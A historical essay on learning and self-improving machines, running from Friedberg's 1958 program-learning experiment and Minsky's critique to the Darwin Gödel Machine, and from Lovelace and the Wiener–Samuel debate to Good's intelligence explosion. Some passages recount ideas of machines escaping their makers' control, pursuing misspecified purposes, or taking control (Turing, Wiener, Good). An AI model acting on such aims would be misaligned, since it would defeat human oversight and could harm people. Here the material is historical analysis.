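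Simulating a computer avoided most of the chaos that Rochester had expected from random instructions. If Herman executed a bad instruction, it could at worst produce a wrong answer, because it could not affect the 704's own program.

But the number of possible programs was enormous. If each instruction calls for one of four operations and names two of 64 storage positions, there are 16,384 possible instructions for each location and more than 10^269 possible programs. Even with only two rival instructions for each location, the Learner can form about 1.8 × 10^19 programs. Friedberg wanted to know whether the machine would have to try an astronomical number of them or could show some judgement.

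In *A Learning Machine* (1958), Friedberg proposed to avoid the search by treating each location separately. The Learner tries many programs and, in each location, favours the instruction that has most often been in use when Herman succeeded. The machine would then have to make only 64 fairly small decisions, provided that a good instruction tends to appear in successful programs whatever the other 63 locations contain.

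In an invented example, Herman has to put the AND of positions 1 and 2 into position 9, and only two locations matter. Location 17 holds either P, which puts the correct AND into position 9, or Q, which puts 0 there. Location 40, later in the program, holds either R, which reverses the digit in position 9, or S, which leaves it alone. The correct program is P followed by S.

| Run | Inputs | Location 17 | Location 40 | Answer | Teacher | P's successes | Q's successes |
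|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1 | P | S | 1 | Right | 1 of 1 | None yet |
| 2 | 1, 1 | Q | S | 0 | Wrong | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 |
| 3 | 0, 1 | P | R | 1 | Wrong | 1 of 2 | 0 of 1 |
| 4 | 0, 0 | Q | S | 0 | Right | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| 5 | 1, 0 | Q | S | 0 | Right | 1 of 2 | 2 of 3 |
| 6 | 0, 0 | P | R | 1 | Wrong | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

After six runs the Learner favours Q, the wrong instruction. It blamed P twice for errors that R caused, and it credited Q twice because the inputs happened to make 0 the right answer. Q will be right three times out of four on random inputs, although it does not use them.

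With only two locations, the Learner can recover. R has failed both times and S has succeeded in three runs out of four, so the Learner will soon settle on S. P will then succeed every time, and will overtake Q as long as the Learner still tries P now and then.

It is much harder to recover when more locations have to cooperate. Suppose P helps only if ten other locations all hold the right one of two rivals, which happens in one program out of 1,024. In the other programs P makes no difference, and Herman is right half the time by luck. P's success rate is then about 50.05 per cent, against 50 per cent for its rival. The typical chance error in a success rate shrinks only with the square root of the number of runs, so it takes about a million runs to make the error as small as this difference.

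### Several hundred thousand errors

Herman did learn a few extremely simple tasks. Friedberg told The Harvard Crimson that the machine had succeeded on the problems he gave it, but that he was not satisfied with how it had done so. He said he was about as close to his ultimate goals as the first person to notice that paper sticks to a comb was to discovering radio. In the abstract of his paper, he claims only "limited success".

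The mathematician Howard Campaigne was blunter in *Some experiments in machine learning* (*Proceedings of the Western Joint Computer Conference*, 1959). He wrote that the machine made several hundred thousand errors before its first successful trial, on one of the simplest tasks Friedberg could imagine. He presumably meant the first program that worked reliably, since a wrong program will often get a one-digit answer right by luck.

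Campaigne calculated that a task made up of two simple tasks would take several hundred thousand times as long as one of them, perhaps a million computer hours. If a simple task takes 300,000 attempts on average, each attempt has a 1 in 300,000 chance of success. If the double task requires both halves to be right in the same attempt, and the halves are independent, the chance is 1 in 300,000 × 300,000, or 1 in 90 billion. Making 90 billion attempts in a million hours allows 0.04 seconds for each. The IBM 704 could execute about 1,600 instructions in that time, which is reasonable for simulating a program of 64 instructions. At this speed, the simple task takes about three hours and twenty minutes, and the double task takes 114 years.

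This calculation assumes that the Teacher gives no credit for half a solution. If the machine could find one half, keep it, and then look for the other, the double task would need only 600,000 attempts, or less than seven hours.

The Teacher gave the machine little information, as in Turing's argument about the child and "Casabianca", but this can only be part of the explanation. Several hundred thousand yes-or-no answers could in principle carry as many binary digits, whereas a program of 64 instructions, with 16,384 possibilities each, takes only 896 digits to write down. The trouble was that the answers depended so little on any one instruction. A program that computed the AND correctly but put it in the wrong position would do no better than a program that did nothing.

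### The second paper

In *A Learning Machine*, part II, Friedberg, Dunham and North (1959) tried to improve the machine's performance by changing how it generated programs and how it rewarded instructions. They also tried "priming" it by giving it some useful instructions at the start.

To see whether scoring individual instructions helped, Friedberg and his colleagues also ran machines without scoring. The machines with scoring generally did better, and the researchers concluded that it could aid learning.

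They also studied automatic debugging, which they treated as a special case of search. If a program of 64 instructions has one wrong instruction, there are about a million ways to replace one instruction (64 × 16,384), and at 0.04 seconds each a machine could try them all in about twelve hours. If two instructions are wrong, and correcting only one makes no visible difference, the machine would have to search more than 500 billion pairs of replacements, and trying them all would take almost 700 years.

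Dividing a problem into parts and working through them in order of difficulty helped. Campaigne's arithmetic no longer applies, because the machine doesn't have to get everything right at once. But someone has to choose the parts, and so does some of the programming, and each part needs its own test of success.

### Worse than chance

In 1961 Marvin Minsky, one of the Dartmouth organisers, reviewed the state of artificial intelligence and described Friedberg's machine as an important example of comparative failure. He wrote that the first version had taken about 1,000 times longer than expected from pure chance. The improved version was still a little worse than chance.

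If Minsky's figure and Campaigne's refer to similar tasks, drawing complete programs at random would have found a solution in a few hundred attempts, far fewer than the Learner needed. The Learner could do so much worse because it changed only a small part of the program at a time. If the program was nowhere near a solution, almost every small change led to another program that failed just as badly, and the Learner could wander among these for a very long time. Minsky called this the "mesa" phenomenon, after the flat-topped hills of the American Southwest, where a climber who can feel only the ground under his feet gets no guidance. Random drawing avoids this problem because it samples from the whole range of possible programs.

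Minsky rejected the claim that the second paper had shown the value of the scoring mechanism. He thought each improvement could have worked just by making the machine take larger, more random steps, which would bring it closer to chance. He wanted to see some results better than chance before arguing about whether the machine was learning. He also noted that the real success, which came from solving a problem in parts, did not use reinforcement.

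I think he is right about this, but the comparison in the second paper is still informative. It shows that a machine that searches by small changes does better with scores than without them. It does not show that searching by small changes was a good idea, because the scores could have helped and still made up for only part of the harm done by the small steps.

Minsky thought the underlying problem was credit assignment. He argued that only a functional group of instructions, such as a subroutine, can deserve credit for a working program, so rewarding single instructions was unlikely to work well. He extended the point to any long task. If winning a chess game involves a million decisions, giving each a millionth of the credit works only if the decisions are nearly independent, and a machine built from independent decisions cannot solve difficult problems. He believed that a learning machine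 needs to build on its previous results and to work through a graded series of problems, each solvable by fairly simple combinations of methods it already has.

A reasonable defence of Friedberg is that chance was a strong competitor only because the tasks were tiny. If random programs solve a simple task in 300 attempts, Campaigne's principle gives 90,000 for two such tasks combined, 27 million for three and 8.1 billion for four, which would take ten years at 0.04 seconds each. Pure chance could not have produced a useful machine either, so it was worth looking for a method that scaled better. Friedberg also said openly how far he was from his goal. Minsky praised the first paper's introduction for its thoughtful discussion of whether the scheme was plausible, but thought the second paper should have acknowledged that the doubts raised there were probably justified.

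Minsky's forecast was less successful. In the same review he wrote that he was not convinced that incremental, statistical learning should play a central role in artificial intelligence, and that he expected it to survive mainly by default. Language models learn this way, through a very large number of small corrections. This works because their adjustable numbers vary smoothly, so the training procedure can calculate, for every number, whether raising it slightly would have made the error larger or smaller. This assigns credit to billions of numbers at once. The instructions in Herman's program could not vary smoothly, so the same calculation was impossible.

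### Partial credit

Around 1990 John Koza, a computer scientist at Stanford University, made program-writing by trial and error work much better. His method, genetic programming, keeps a population of programs, scores each one on many test cases, and breeds new programs mainly from the better scorers. It differs from Friedberg's method in two ways that help explain why Herman failed.

The first is that the scores are graded. Suppose the task is to find the majority of three binary digits A, B and C, which is 1 if at least two of them are 1. There are eight possible inputs, so scores run from 0 to 8. "(A and B) or (A and C)" scores 7, because it is wrong only when A is 0 and the other two are 1. "(A or B) and C" also scores 7, because it is wrong only when C is 0 and the other two are 1. A Teacher that accepted only programs with all eight answers right would reject both, just as it would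 reject a program with no right answers.

Second, Koza's method recombines whole pieces of programs. It treats a program as a nested expression and replaces a piece of one parent with a piece of another. If it replaces "(A and C)" in the first parent with the whole of the second, the result is "(A and B) or ((A or B) and C)", which is correct in all eight cases. The borrowed piece still does the same calculation after the move, so this method is closer to Minsky's functional groups than rewarding whatever was in location 17.

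Most exchanges produce something worse, and I chose this example so that the right exchange would be easy to find. Graded scores can also mislead, because a program with 7 right answers out of 8 may be a dead end, and the path to the best program may run through bad ones. Even so, genetic programming went far beyond Herman's tasks. Koza's group eventually used it to design electronic circuits that matched patented inventions, though with much more computing power than Friedberg had.

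Koza's method still randomly chose which pieces of program to exchange, without any information about what each piece was for, and relied on the scores to sort the results.

### A language model that proposes the changes

Language models trained on millions of programs removed this limitation, because they can propose a change for a reason and a fair share of their changes will at least run. *Evolution through Large Models*, a project of the early 2020s, used such models in place of random mutation, and Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve later worked in a similar way. In these systems, though, the language model improves a separate program rather than itself.

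Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried to close this loop in *Darwin Gödel Machine*. The name comes partly from the Gödel machine, a theoretical design by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber that would rewrite its own code only after proving that the change would help. In practice, most changes can't be proven to help, so the new system tests each one instead.

It begins with a single coding agent, which is a program, written in Python, that lets a language model act on a computer. The first agent has just two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. An archive stores every agent that can still edit code. Each of 80 rounds works as follows:

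1. The system picks a parent from the archive. Agents with high scores and few offspring have the best chance, but every agent has some chance.
2. The parent examines the records of its own attempts at the test tasks and proposes a feature that it lacks.
3. The parent writes this feature into a copy of its own code.
4. The new agent attempts 10 tasks, and goes on to more if it can still edit code. The strongest attempt up to 200.

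Step 2 is the biggest difference from Herman. The Learner received only the information that a run had failed, but this agent has a record of what it did, which may show, for example, that it replaced a whole file when it needed to change one line. It is also scored on many tasks, so small improvements can be detected. As a result, it needed 80 new programs where Herman needed several hundred thousand attempts, although each of the 80 took far more computation.

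The two sets of test tasks were SWE-bench, in which an agent repairs or extends existing Python projects, and Polyglot, in which it mostly writes solutions from scratch in several programming languages. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved.

| Test | First agent | Best agent found |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench subset | 20.0 | 50.0 |
| Polyglot, the 50 tasks used in the search | 14.0 | 38.0 |
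| Polyglot, all tasks | 14.2 | 30.7 |
| SWE-bench, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet instead of 3.5 | 19.0 | 59.5 |
| SWE-bench, with o3-mini | 23.0 | 33.0 |
| Polyglot, with the best agent from the SWE-bench search | 14.2 | 28.9 |
| SWE-bench, with the best agent from the Polyglot search | 20.0 | 24.5 |

The two Polyglot rows suggest that the search somewhat overestimates its best agent. The first agent did equally well on the 50 tasks and on the full set, but the best agent dropped from 38.0 to 30.7, probably because choosing the winner by its score on 50 tasks favoured an agent that was partly lucky or suited to those tasks. The 50.0 per cent on SWE-bench may be a little high for the same reason, since it also comes from tasks that the search used.

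The improvement is real, however, because it carried over to other tasks and another model. An agent that had practised only on SWE-bench doubled the starting score on Polyglot. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a newer model from Anthropic, did no better than its predecessor with the original tools, but it solved three times as many tasks with the evolved ones. A human programmer would recognise the useful changes, such as viewing a file by lines, editing by replacing a piece of text, and making several attempts at a task and having a model choose the best.

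Zhang and colleagues ran two comparisons that correspond to the dispute over Friedberg's second paper. In one, the first agent made every modification. The system's gains tapered off quickly, which is evidence that a better coding agent is also better at improving coding agents. In the other, the system had no archive and always built on its latest working version. This also did worse, because one bad change made further progress harder. In the SWE-bench run, the line of descent that led to the best agent included two changes that lowered the score, at rounds 4 and 56. Friedberg's Learner had no comparable way to go back and try a different branch.

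This is a limited form of self-modification, judged by what the programmers fixed and what they left open. The agent could rewrite its tools and its way of working, but not the language model, the archive, or the rule for choosing parents. Since each child is a new version that may be better than its parent, it is also a modest case of successor design. But most of the intelligence is in the language model, which did not change over the 80 rounds, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the model's abilities limit the whole system. They say the agent could in principle rewrite the training program for its own model, but they left this for future work because of the computing it would need. A single SWE-bench run already took about two weeks. The best agent was comparable to the best open-source agent that the SWE-bench team had checked, but fell short of the best commercial ones.

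The method also assumes that coding tests measure the ability to improve oneself. This is plausible for an agent made of code, but much less so for a system meant to get better at, say, medicine, because skill at treating patients would not help it rewrite its program.

Several successors address particular weaknesses. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by a measure of a whole "clade", an agent and its descendants. This is a sensible response to the two dips in the SWE-bench run, where an agent's own score was a poor guide to how its descendants would perform. The problem is again credit assignment, now across generations instead of instructions. The same survey describes Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while working on a task.

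Hyperagents, a 2026 system by a group that also includes Zhang, goes further. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Hyperagents and the earlier Gödel Agent make the procedure for modifying the agent editable too, and the two achieved gains in more than one field. Solomonoff had planned something similar for his inference machine in 1956.

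## Could a machine do more than its programmer put into it?

Proposals for self-improving machines had to answer an objection older than the electronic computer. In the 1840s the English mathematician Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer Charles Babbage designed but never finished. She wrote that the engine had "no pretensions to originate anything" and could do whatever we know how to order it to perform. If the same is true of every computer, a machine can improve itself only in ways its programmer already understands.

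"Originate" can mean several things, and people on both sides of the dispute tended to switch between these meanings. A machine might do something its programmer did not foresee, do a task better than he can, or form an aim that he did not give it. These are separate abilities. A desk calculator multiplies better than the engineer who built it, but it has no aims and rarely does anything he did not foresee.

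### Machines that surprise their makers

In 1949 the physicist Douglas Hartree quoted Lovelace and added that her remark did not rule out electronic equipment that learns. Turing agreed with him. Lovelace had seen no evidence that the Analytical Engine could originate anything, but Turing thought it might have had that ability. It was a universal machine, so with enough storage and speed it could have imitated any other digital machine, including one that learns.

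Another version of the objection is that a machine can never surprise us. Turing replied that machines surprised him very often, largely because he worked out what they would do in a "hurried, slipshod fashion". He expected critics to say that the surprise was his own creative act and did the machine no credit. He answered that the same is true of a surprise from a person or a book.

Surprising a programmer is weak evidence that a machine does more than the programmer put into it, since a coin can surprise the person who tosses it. Turing's better point was that people wrongly assume that anyone who knows a fact also knows everything that follows from it. A program that finds the smallest factor of a number above 1 needs only a few instructions. It divides the number by 2, then 3, then 4, and so on until there is no remainder. A programmer can understand every instruction without knowing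 that the smallest such factor of 536,870,911 is 233, which the program finds after 232 divisions.

Turing also compared ideas to neutrons entering an atomic pile. In a small pile, the disturbance from each neutron dies away. Above a critical size, the disturbance grows until it destroys the pile. He thought most human minds were "subcritical", because an idea presented to them produces less than one idea in reply on average, while a few minds respond with a whole theory. If each idea leads to 0.9 others, a single idea produces a total of ten, counting itself. If each leads to 1.1, there are about 1,300 after fifty rounds, and the number keeps growing. Turing asked whether a machine could be supercritical but did not answer. He called the analogy a recitation "tending to produce belief", not a convincing argument.

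Turing's reply about learning is the most relevant to self-improvement. Someone programming an ordinary calculation tries to keep a clear picture of the machine's state at every moment, but the teacher of a learning machine will often be "very largely ignorant" of what is going on inside it, although he may be able to predict some of its behaviour. Turing thought this made it strange to claim that a machine can do only what we know how to order it to do.

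In January 1959 Good made a similar point about judgement. If a programmer specifies how a machine should judge something, such as the chances of winning from a chess position, the machine is applying the programmer's rules and not judging. Good imagined a machine built largely of random electrical networks, which a teacher would train by reward and punishment. The reward might be a chemical that the teacher poured over the machine to make the artificial neurons it had just used fire more easily. If the machine was very complicated and learned to judge sensibly, Good thought one could fairly say that it made its own judgements, because its makers would not know how it made them.

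Under this criterion, a decision would stop being a judgement if an engineer spent a year tracing the machine's connections and worked out how it had reached the decision, even though nothing about the machine had changed. Good also required that the machine's judgements not be deducible from the ones its operator fed in, which avoids this problem. He advised anyone who wanted a machine with a "mind of its own" to let it learn, at some stage, directly from its own successes and failures.

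### Where the extra information comes from

A machine can baffle its makers without being good at anything, but W. Ross Ashby, who built the homeostat, asked about ability in the title of a 1952 article, "Can a Mechanical Chess-Player Outplay its Designer?" A program might outplay its designer simply by calculating faster. According to Scientific American's *To Beat a Computer at Chess, Prevent It from Learning* (1950), a chess computer might well defeat the program's designer, although he could easily weaken its play.

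Ashby asked the broader question of whether a machine can show more "design" than its designer put into it. He concluded that it can if the designer builds it to use information from its own experience, because part of the design then comes from the environment.

*Design for an Intelligence Amplifier* (Ashby, 1956) explained how a machine could do more than its programmer put into it by treating problem-solving as selection. A child doodling at random might write "cos²x + sin²x = 1", but he is just as likely to write that it equals 2. Random activity will eventually produce every answer, so the hard part is rejecting the wrong ones.

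Suppose a chess player writes a program that can use any of sixteen openings. Because of a weakness he doesn't know he has, the program will beat him with one of the openings and lose with the others. The program tries the openings in random order and, after its first win, always uses the one that won.

Picking one opening out of sixteen takes four binary digits of information, since four yes-or-no questions are enough to narrow sixteen down to one. Suppose the program loses four games and wins the fifth. The four losses reduce the possibilities from sixteen to twelve, which provides log₂(16/12), or about 0.4 digits. The win reduces them from twelve to one, which provides log₂ 12, or about 3.6. All 4 digits came from the games. The player could not have put this information into the program because he did not have it. If a player with a different weakness ran the same program, it would settle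 on a different opening.

The player did supply the list of openings and the rule that winning is good. Ashby anticipated a similar objection to the homeostat, since he had provided the roughly 300,000 combinations of connections it could try. He had taken them from a table of random numbers without foreseeing which would work, and he pointed out that a noisy vacuum tube could replace the table and supply endless variation. This answers the objection about the list but not the one about the rule, because Ashby had also decided that the needles should stay in the centre.

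Ashby's account fits Samuel's later work well, because master games supplied information that Samuel did not have. It fits less well when the program played against itself, because those games added no outside information. If the program made no random choices, its final weights followed from its instructions and the rules of checkers, just as 233 follows from the division program. Turing's point about consequences explains this case better, because Samuel had put in everything that determined the weights but did not know what they would be.

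### Wiener and Samuel in *Science*

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Norbert Wiener (1960) rejected the popular view that a machine can produce only what people have put into it. People had used that view to dismiss the Victorian novelist Samuel Butler's prediction that machines might take control of mankind. Wiener argued that machines "can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers", and that this could make learning machines both effective and dangerous.

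Wiener's main evidence was checkers. He wrote that learning machines could clearly beat the person who had programmed them after 10 to 20 hours of play, about twice the time Samuel had claimed. People who had played against the machines reported that they showed originality in both their tactics and the weighting of their strategy. Wiener concluded that these machines "most definitely escape from the completely effective control" of their maker.

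Wiener ranked machines by how much of their own policy they could change. The lowest kind plays with fixed weights, so its opponent finds it rigid. A machine one level up periodically stops to study its past games and work out which weights would have best fitted the wins. A machine above that would also have to decide how much of its record was still relevant, and each level requires studying a much longer past than the one below. Wiener saw no foreseeable limit to how high machines could rise in this ranking, although he expected the brain to stay ahead at some level for a long time.

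He conceded that people may eventually be able to understand any machine they build, but thought they might do so too late. Samuel's program, for example, executes about 1.3 billion instructions in nine hours of play on the IBM 704. A clerk who followed one instruction every ten seconds, day and night, would need about 400 years to check them all.

Slow human understanding matters most when the machine is pursuing the wrong purpose. Wiener imagined a bottle factory with a program that maximises output. Its owner might go bankrupt with a stock of unsaleable bottles before he learned that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener also thought learning machines would probably control the button in a nuclear war one day. Nobody could train them on real wars, so they would have to learn from war games. If the rules for winning the game did not match what the country wanted,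 the machine might win on points at the cost of national survival. He warned that we had better be sure that the purpose we put into a machine is "the purpose which we really desire". Good included a condition about control in his own argument in 1965.

Samuel replied in *Science* on 16 September 1960. In a passage reproduced in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*, he wrote that a machine "is not a genie", does not work by magic and has no will. He argued that, apart from the occasional malfunction, nothing comes out of a machine that has not been put in. In his view, the intentions it seems to have are those its programmer specified in advance, or subsidiary ones it derives from them by following the programmer's rules.

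Samuel can make this argument even though his own program could beat him, because his rules for adjusting the weights, applied to the games, determined every weight the program found. He wrote the rules but not the weights, so whether the program produced anything he had not put in depends on whether one counts the weights.

Much of Samuel's reply misses Wiener's argument, because the bottle factory needs no will of its own. Its program carries out the intention its programmer specified, and the owner goes bankrupt because he wanted something else. Samuel's "subsidiary" intentions allow for the same kind of trouble, since a programmer who writes the rules for deriving them may not foresee them. Samuel's reply is stronger against Wiener's comparison of machines with slaves. Wiener wrote that complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together, and imagined a clever Greek slave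 dominating his Roman master. But the slave had desires of his own before anyone enslaved him, and Wiener did not explain how a machine would acquire any.

At least some newspapers gave the public mainly the reassuring side. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist* reproduces a 1960 newspaper page with a headline in which IBM's experts say electronic brains are no threat. IBM sold computers and employed Samuel, so it had an interest in the outcome, but this does not make his argument wrong.

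Samuel had not changed his mind twenty years later. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) called Wiener's worry about automation an "almost paranoid obsession" and considered his fears largely unjustified, because computers had contributed so much to human progress. But few computers of the 1960s and 1970s learned anything, so their record is little evidence about machines that do. Samuel also recalled that in 1952 Wiener had thought the dangers of machines were merely those of "our own stupidities and shortcomings", which is close to what Samuel argued in 1960.

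### What the experiments settled

By 1960 it was clear that machines did things their programmers had not foreseen. Samuel had to change his program's learning procedure several times because it behaved in ways he had not predicted.

His program also showed, for one game, that a machine can learn to do better than its author. It did not have to be a strong player to show this, because the question was whether the author's ability sets a limit. But nobody had shown that a machine could learn to write programs better than its author. Friedberg could have written a correct program for Herman's simplest task in a few minutes, far faster than the Learner found one. To design better machines, a machine would have to outdo people at that kind of work, although people could still give it its aim.

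None of the experiments tested whether a machine can originate an aim. Every author fixed the aim and gave the program no way to change it. Samuel's program could not change how it scored piece advantage, and Herman could not change the Teacher.

Samuel's program did acquire subsidiary aims. As its weights changed, it began to steer towards positions with particular properties. Turing's child machine would have done something similar if it had produced its own imperatives about which methods to use. Samuel allowed for this in his reply to Wiener, so their remaining disagreement is about ultimate aims.

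Samuel argued that anyone who disagreed with him must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion and people's actions are as mechanical as a machine's. Turing had been willing to consider the mechanical view. He compared the search for the mind to peeling an onion. Each time we explain some operation of the brain mechanically, we say it is only a skin and look for the real mind underneath. If the last skin has nothing in it, the whole mind is mechanical.

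Samuel's two options also leave out the view, accepted by many philosophers, that the human will is real and works mechanically. In that case a machine could in principle have a will too, and Samuel would need to explain what people have that his program lacked. The difference can't be that people weren't given their first aims, because infants don't choose to want food and warmth.

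## When did the aim become machines that design better machines?

Good stated this aim in an IBM lecture in December 1958, and a footnote in one of his later works suggests that he had the idea by 1951. Others developed parts of it at about the same time, for other purposes. Turing wrote about programs that alter themselves, von Neumann about machines that build machines, and Ashby about machines that solve problems too hard for their designers, but none of them proposed having a machine design a better one.

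The aim did not come from successful experiments either. Good gave his lecture months before Samuel's paper on checkers appeared, and Friedberg's first results, published earlier that year, were not encouraging.

### Ideas that multiply

In 1950, Turing wrote that a machine could help to make up its own programs. He was answering the claim that no machine could be the subject of its own thought, one of several things people said machines would never do. He argued that a machine solving the equation x² − 40x − 11 = 0 has the equation as its subject matter, so a machine working on its own programs has itself as its subject matter. It would change them "so as to achieve some purpose more effectively". The purpose stays fixed, and Turing did not suggest that one change would make the machine better at finding the next.

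Only the ideas multiply in Turing's comparison of a mind with an atomic pile, although it sounds closer to Good's "intelligence explosion". A pile does not grow as its neutrons multiply, and a "supercritical" mind might be no cleverer after working out a whole theory. For Good's argument to follow, some of the ideas would have to be designs for a more intelligent machine.

In the same paper, Turing answered people who thought that Gödel's theorem, a result about the limits of logical systems, proved the human mind superior to any machine. He wrote that there might be men cleverer than any given machine, but there might be "other machines cleverer again, and so on". He did not say where the cleverer machines would come from.

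In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for the BBC radio programme *The '51 Society*, Turing (1951) said he thought that once machines had begun to think, they would soon surpass human abilities. They would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. At some stage people would have to expect the machines to take control, as in Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*. Turing expected machines to overtake people through continued learning, rather than by designing better machines.

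### Machines that build machines

In a September 1948 talk, *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, the mathematician John von Neumann asked whether a machine can build another as complicated as itself. He returned to the question in his Illinois lectures of December 1949, which Arthur Burks edited after von Neumann's death as part of *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*.

Von Neumann pointed out that there are two opposite and seemingly obvious answers to whether a machine can build another as complicated as itself. A machine tool is more complicated than the things it makes, and a machine that builds another must apparently contain a complete plan of it and the means to carry out the plan, so each machine should be less complicated than the one that built it. But living things produce offspring as complicated as themselves, and over long periods evolution has produced complicated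 organisms from simple ones.

To resolve this, he imagined an automaton floating among an unlimited supply of simple parts. There are about a dozen kinds, including girders, switches, "muscles" that contract, and devices for welding and cutting. The automaton has three main components. A builds any machine from a coded description, which is itself a chain of parts. B copies such chains. C controls the other two. If the automaton carries a description of A, B and C, it can reproduce as follows:

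1. C makes B turn the description into two copies.
2. C makes A build a new A, B and C from one copy, which A uses up in the process.
3. C ties the other copy to the new automaton and cuts the two loose.

B copies the description without interpreting it, so the description does not have to contain a description of itself, which would need to contain another, and so on forever. If B makes only two copies, the parent has no description left and cannot repeat the process, but Burks notes that making three would solve this.

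Von Neumann concluded that an automaton below a minimum level of complication can build only simpler ones. Above this "critical size", he said in 1949, the process can become "explosive" if arranged properly, with each automaton producing others more complex and capable than itself. He guessed that the threshold lay in the millions of parts, though he admitted he had no good estimate.

Von Neumann's construction shows how a machine can produce its equal, but it gives less support to the idea that a machine can produce something more complicated than itself. The constructor, A, can do so only from a description at least as complicated as the new device, and someone has to supply that description. In von Neumann's scheme, new descriptions come from random changes. Suppose the automaton also carries a description of a fourth device, D, which it builds along with each copy of itself. If a random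 change hits the description of D, the offspring makes a different device and can still reproduce. If it hits the description of A, the copier B or the controller C, the next generation is usually sterile. With, say, a million elements describing A, B and C and 10,000 describing D, only about one change in a hundred would leave reproduction intact, and few of those would improve anything.

In a manuscript of 1952 and 1953, von Neumann listed five questions about automata. He expected to show that automata can construct other automata and reproduce themselves. He left open the fifth question, whether construction can progress from simpler and less efficient automata to better ones, and wrote that answering it would first require a clearer idea of what "efficiency" means.

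People disagree about what von Neumann was aiming at. According to *From Idea to Reality*, a history of self-reproducing machines, he wanted to use self-reproduction and evolution to get complex automata that could solve real problems. *Von Neumann and Natural Selection* treats his complexity threshold as the minimum at which evolution by natural selection can work. On either reading, improvement comes from variation and selection, and no automaton understands what it is building. Good wanted to replace this process. In his 1958 lecture, he called natural evolution "extremely wasteful and blind" and pointed out that people can control artificial selection intelligently.

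### The "singularity" remark

Many people trace the idea of an intelligence explosion to a different remark of von Neumann's. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam, in the obituary *John von Neumann*, recalled a conversation with his friend about the ever accelerating progress of technology and changes in the way people live. These seemed to be leading to "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which life could not go on in its familiar form. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving normally.

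The science-fiction writer and mathematician Vernor Vinge made the word "singularity" famous in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* (1993), where he used it for the creation of intelligence greater than ours. He quoted Ulam's report of a conversation with von Neumann, but added that von Neumann appeared to be thinking of normal progress, not superhuman intellect. The report supports this reading, since it mentions technology and the human way of life but no thinking machines. It is also Ulam's summary, so even the words may not be von Neumann's.

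The threshold of complication is the better evidence that von Neumann was a forerunner. But by "complication" he meant how involved an object's actions can be, and his main examples were living organisms, such as a bacterium, which is above the threshold. Vinge was right to find the essence of his own idea in Good, whose 1965 article he quoted next.

### An amplifier for intelligence

Ashby came closest to asking for a superhuman problem-solver. His 1956 design starts from the observation that tests had found very few people with an IQ above 150 and none above 200. The Romans, he wrote, might have considered breeding stronger slaves, but the real advance came when engineers learned to use the power in nature. A workman whose muscles provide a tenth of a horsepower can now control a thousand. If someone had an amplifier of the same ratio for his mind, he could bring an IQ of a million to his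 problems. (The figure has no clear meaning, because IQ scores mostly rank people against one another, but the ambition is obvious.)

Ashby proposed selecting in two stages. His example is a man who wants a plumber and hesitates between Brown and Green, the only two he knows. Choosing Green takes one bit of selection. His secretary then has to find Green's number among 50,000 in the directory, which takes 15.6 bits. The man's small choice leads to a much larger one, just as a stoker's shovelling releases far more energy from the coal than the shovelling uses. A designer could likewise specify a few conditions for a society, such as fewer than 100,000 unemployed, fewer than ten violent crimes a week and at least £500 a year for every family. The machine would then search for a stable organisation that met them.

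Ashby recognised that the search could take impossibly long. If a solution has a thousand components with a hundred possibilities each, trying every combination is hopeless at any speed. But if the machine can settle each component separately, it needs only 100,000 trials, which take a little over a day at one a second. Ashby thought social and economic problems often divide up in this way. Friedberg had a similar hope for his Learner two years later, but the instructions of a program turned out to depend on one another far too much. The parts of a machine's design probably depend on one another in much the same way.

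In the same paper, Ashby told his readers to distinguish "our problem", which is to design and build the solving machine, from the machine's problem, which is whatever we want it to solve. He kept the two separate throughout. His amplifier would run an economy or settle international disputes, and people would design the next amplifier, just as steam engines do a great deal of work without inventing better steam engines. Good proposed giving the machine the design problem too.

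### From a lizard to Newton

Good took this step in the last paragraphs of his 1958 lecture, which is mostly about perceptrons, machines made of artificial neurons that learn to recognise shapes. He said that once somebody had designed a good enough machine, at a cost of perhaps $100 million, it could design a better one. "At this point an 'explosion' will clearly occur", he said, and people would hand over all the problems of science and technology to machines and no longer need to work. He thought this might lead to a Utopia or to the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem, and that the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings.

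Good also used the phrase "critical size", but in a different sense. He suspected that no mechanical brain would be much use until it was close to that size. If so, people would go very quickly from having no good machine to having a great many excellent ones. He therefore saw value in modest programs that played checkers or proved theorems on ordinary computers, because they would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt.

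The words "critical" and "explosive" recur in Turing, von Neumann and Good, which makes their ideas look more alike than they are. Turing applied the nuclear metaphor to ideas in a mind, von Neumann to the number of parts in an automaton, and Good to the size of an artificial brain. All three were writing after physicists had built the atomic bomb, so the metaphor was an obvious one.

In the lecture, Good asserted the explosion in one sentence, without arguing for it. *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, his 1962 essay in a collection of speculative essays, gave the steps. Good suggested first building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, one "totally unable to play draughts". He reasoned that a lizard is limited by its small brain, so one could probably build a machine with the latent intelligence of a baby at many times the expense, and a baby Newton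 or better for slightly more. "We could then educate it and teach it its own construction", he wrote, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical machine. Science would then develop explosively, and human scientists might have to accept a lesser role.

Good kept the child machine and made Turing's plan the first stage of his own. He would train the machine like a baby, by demonstration, reward and punishment, and later by talking to it as well, much as Turing had added orders to rewards. Turing expected the experimenter to try one child machine, judge how well it learned and think of a better one. Good instead gave that job to the machine once it was educated, and its education would include the design of machines like itself.

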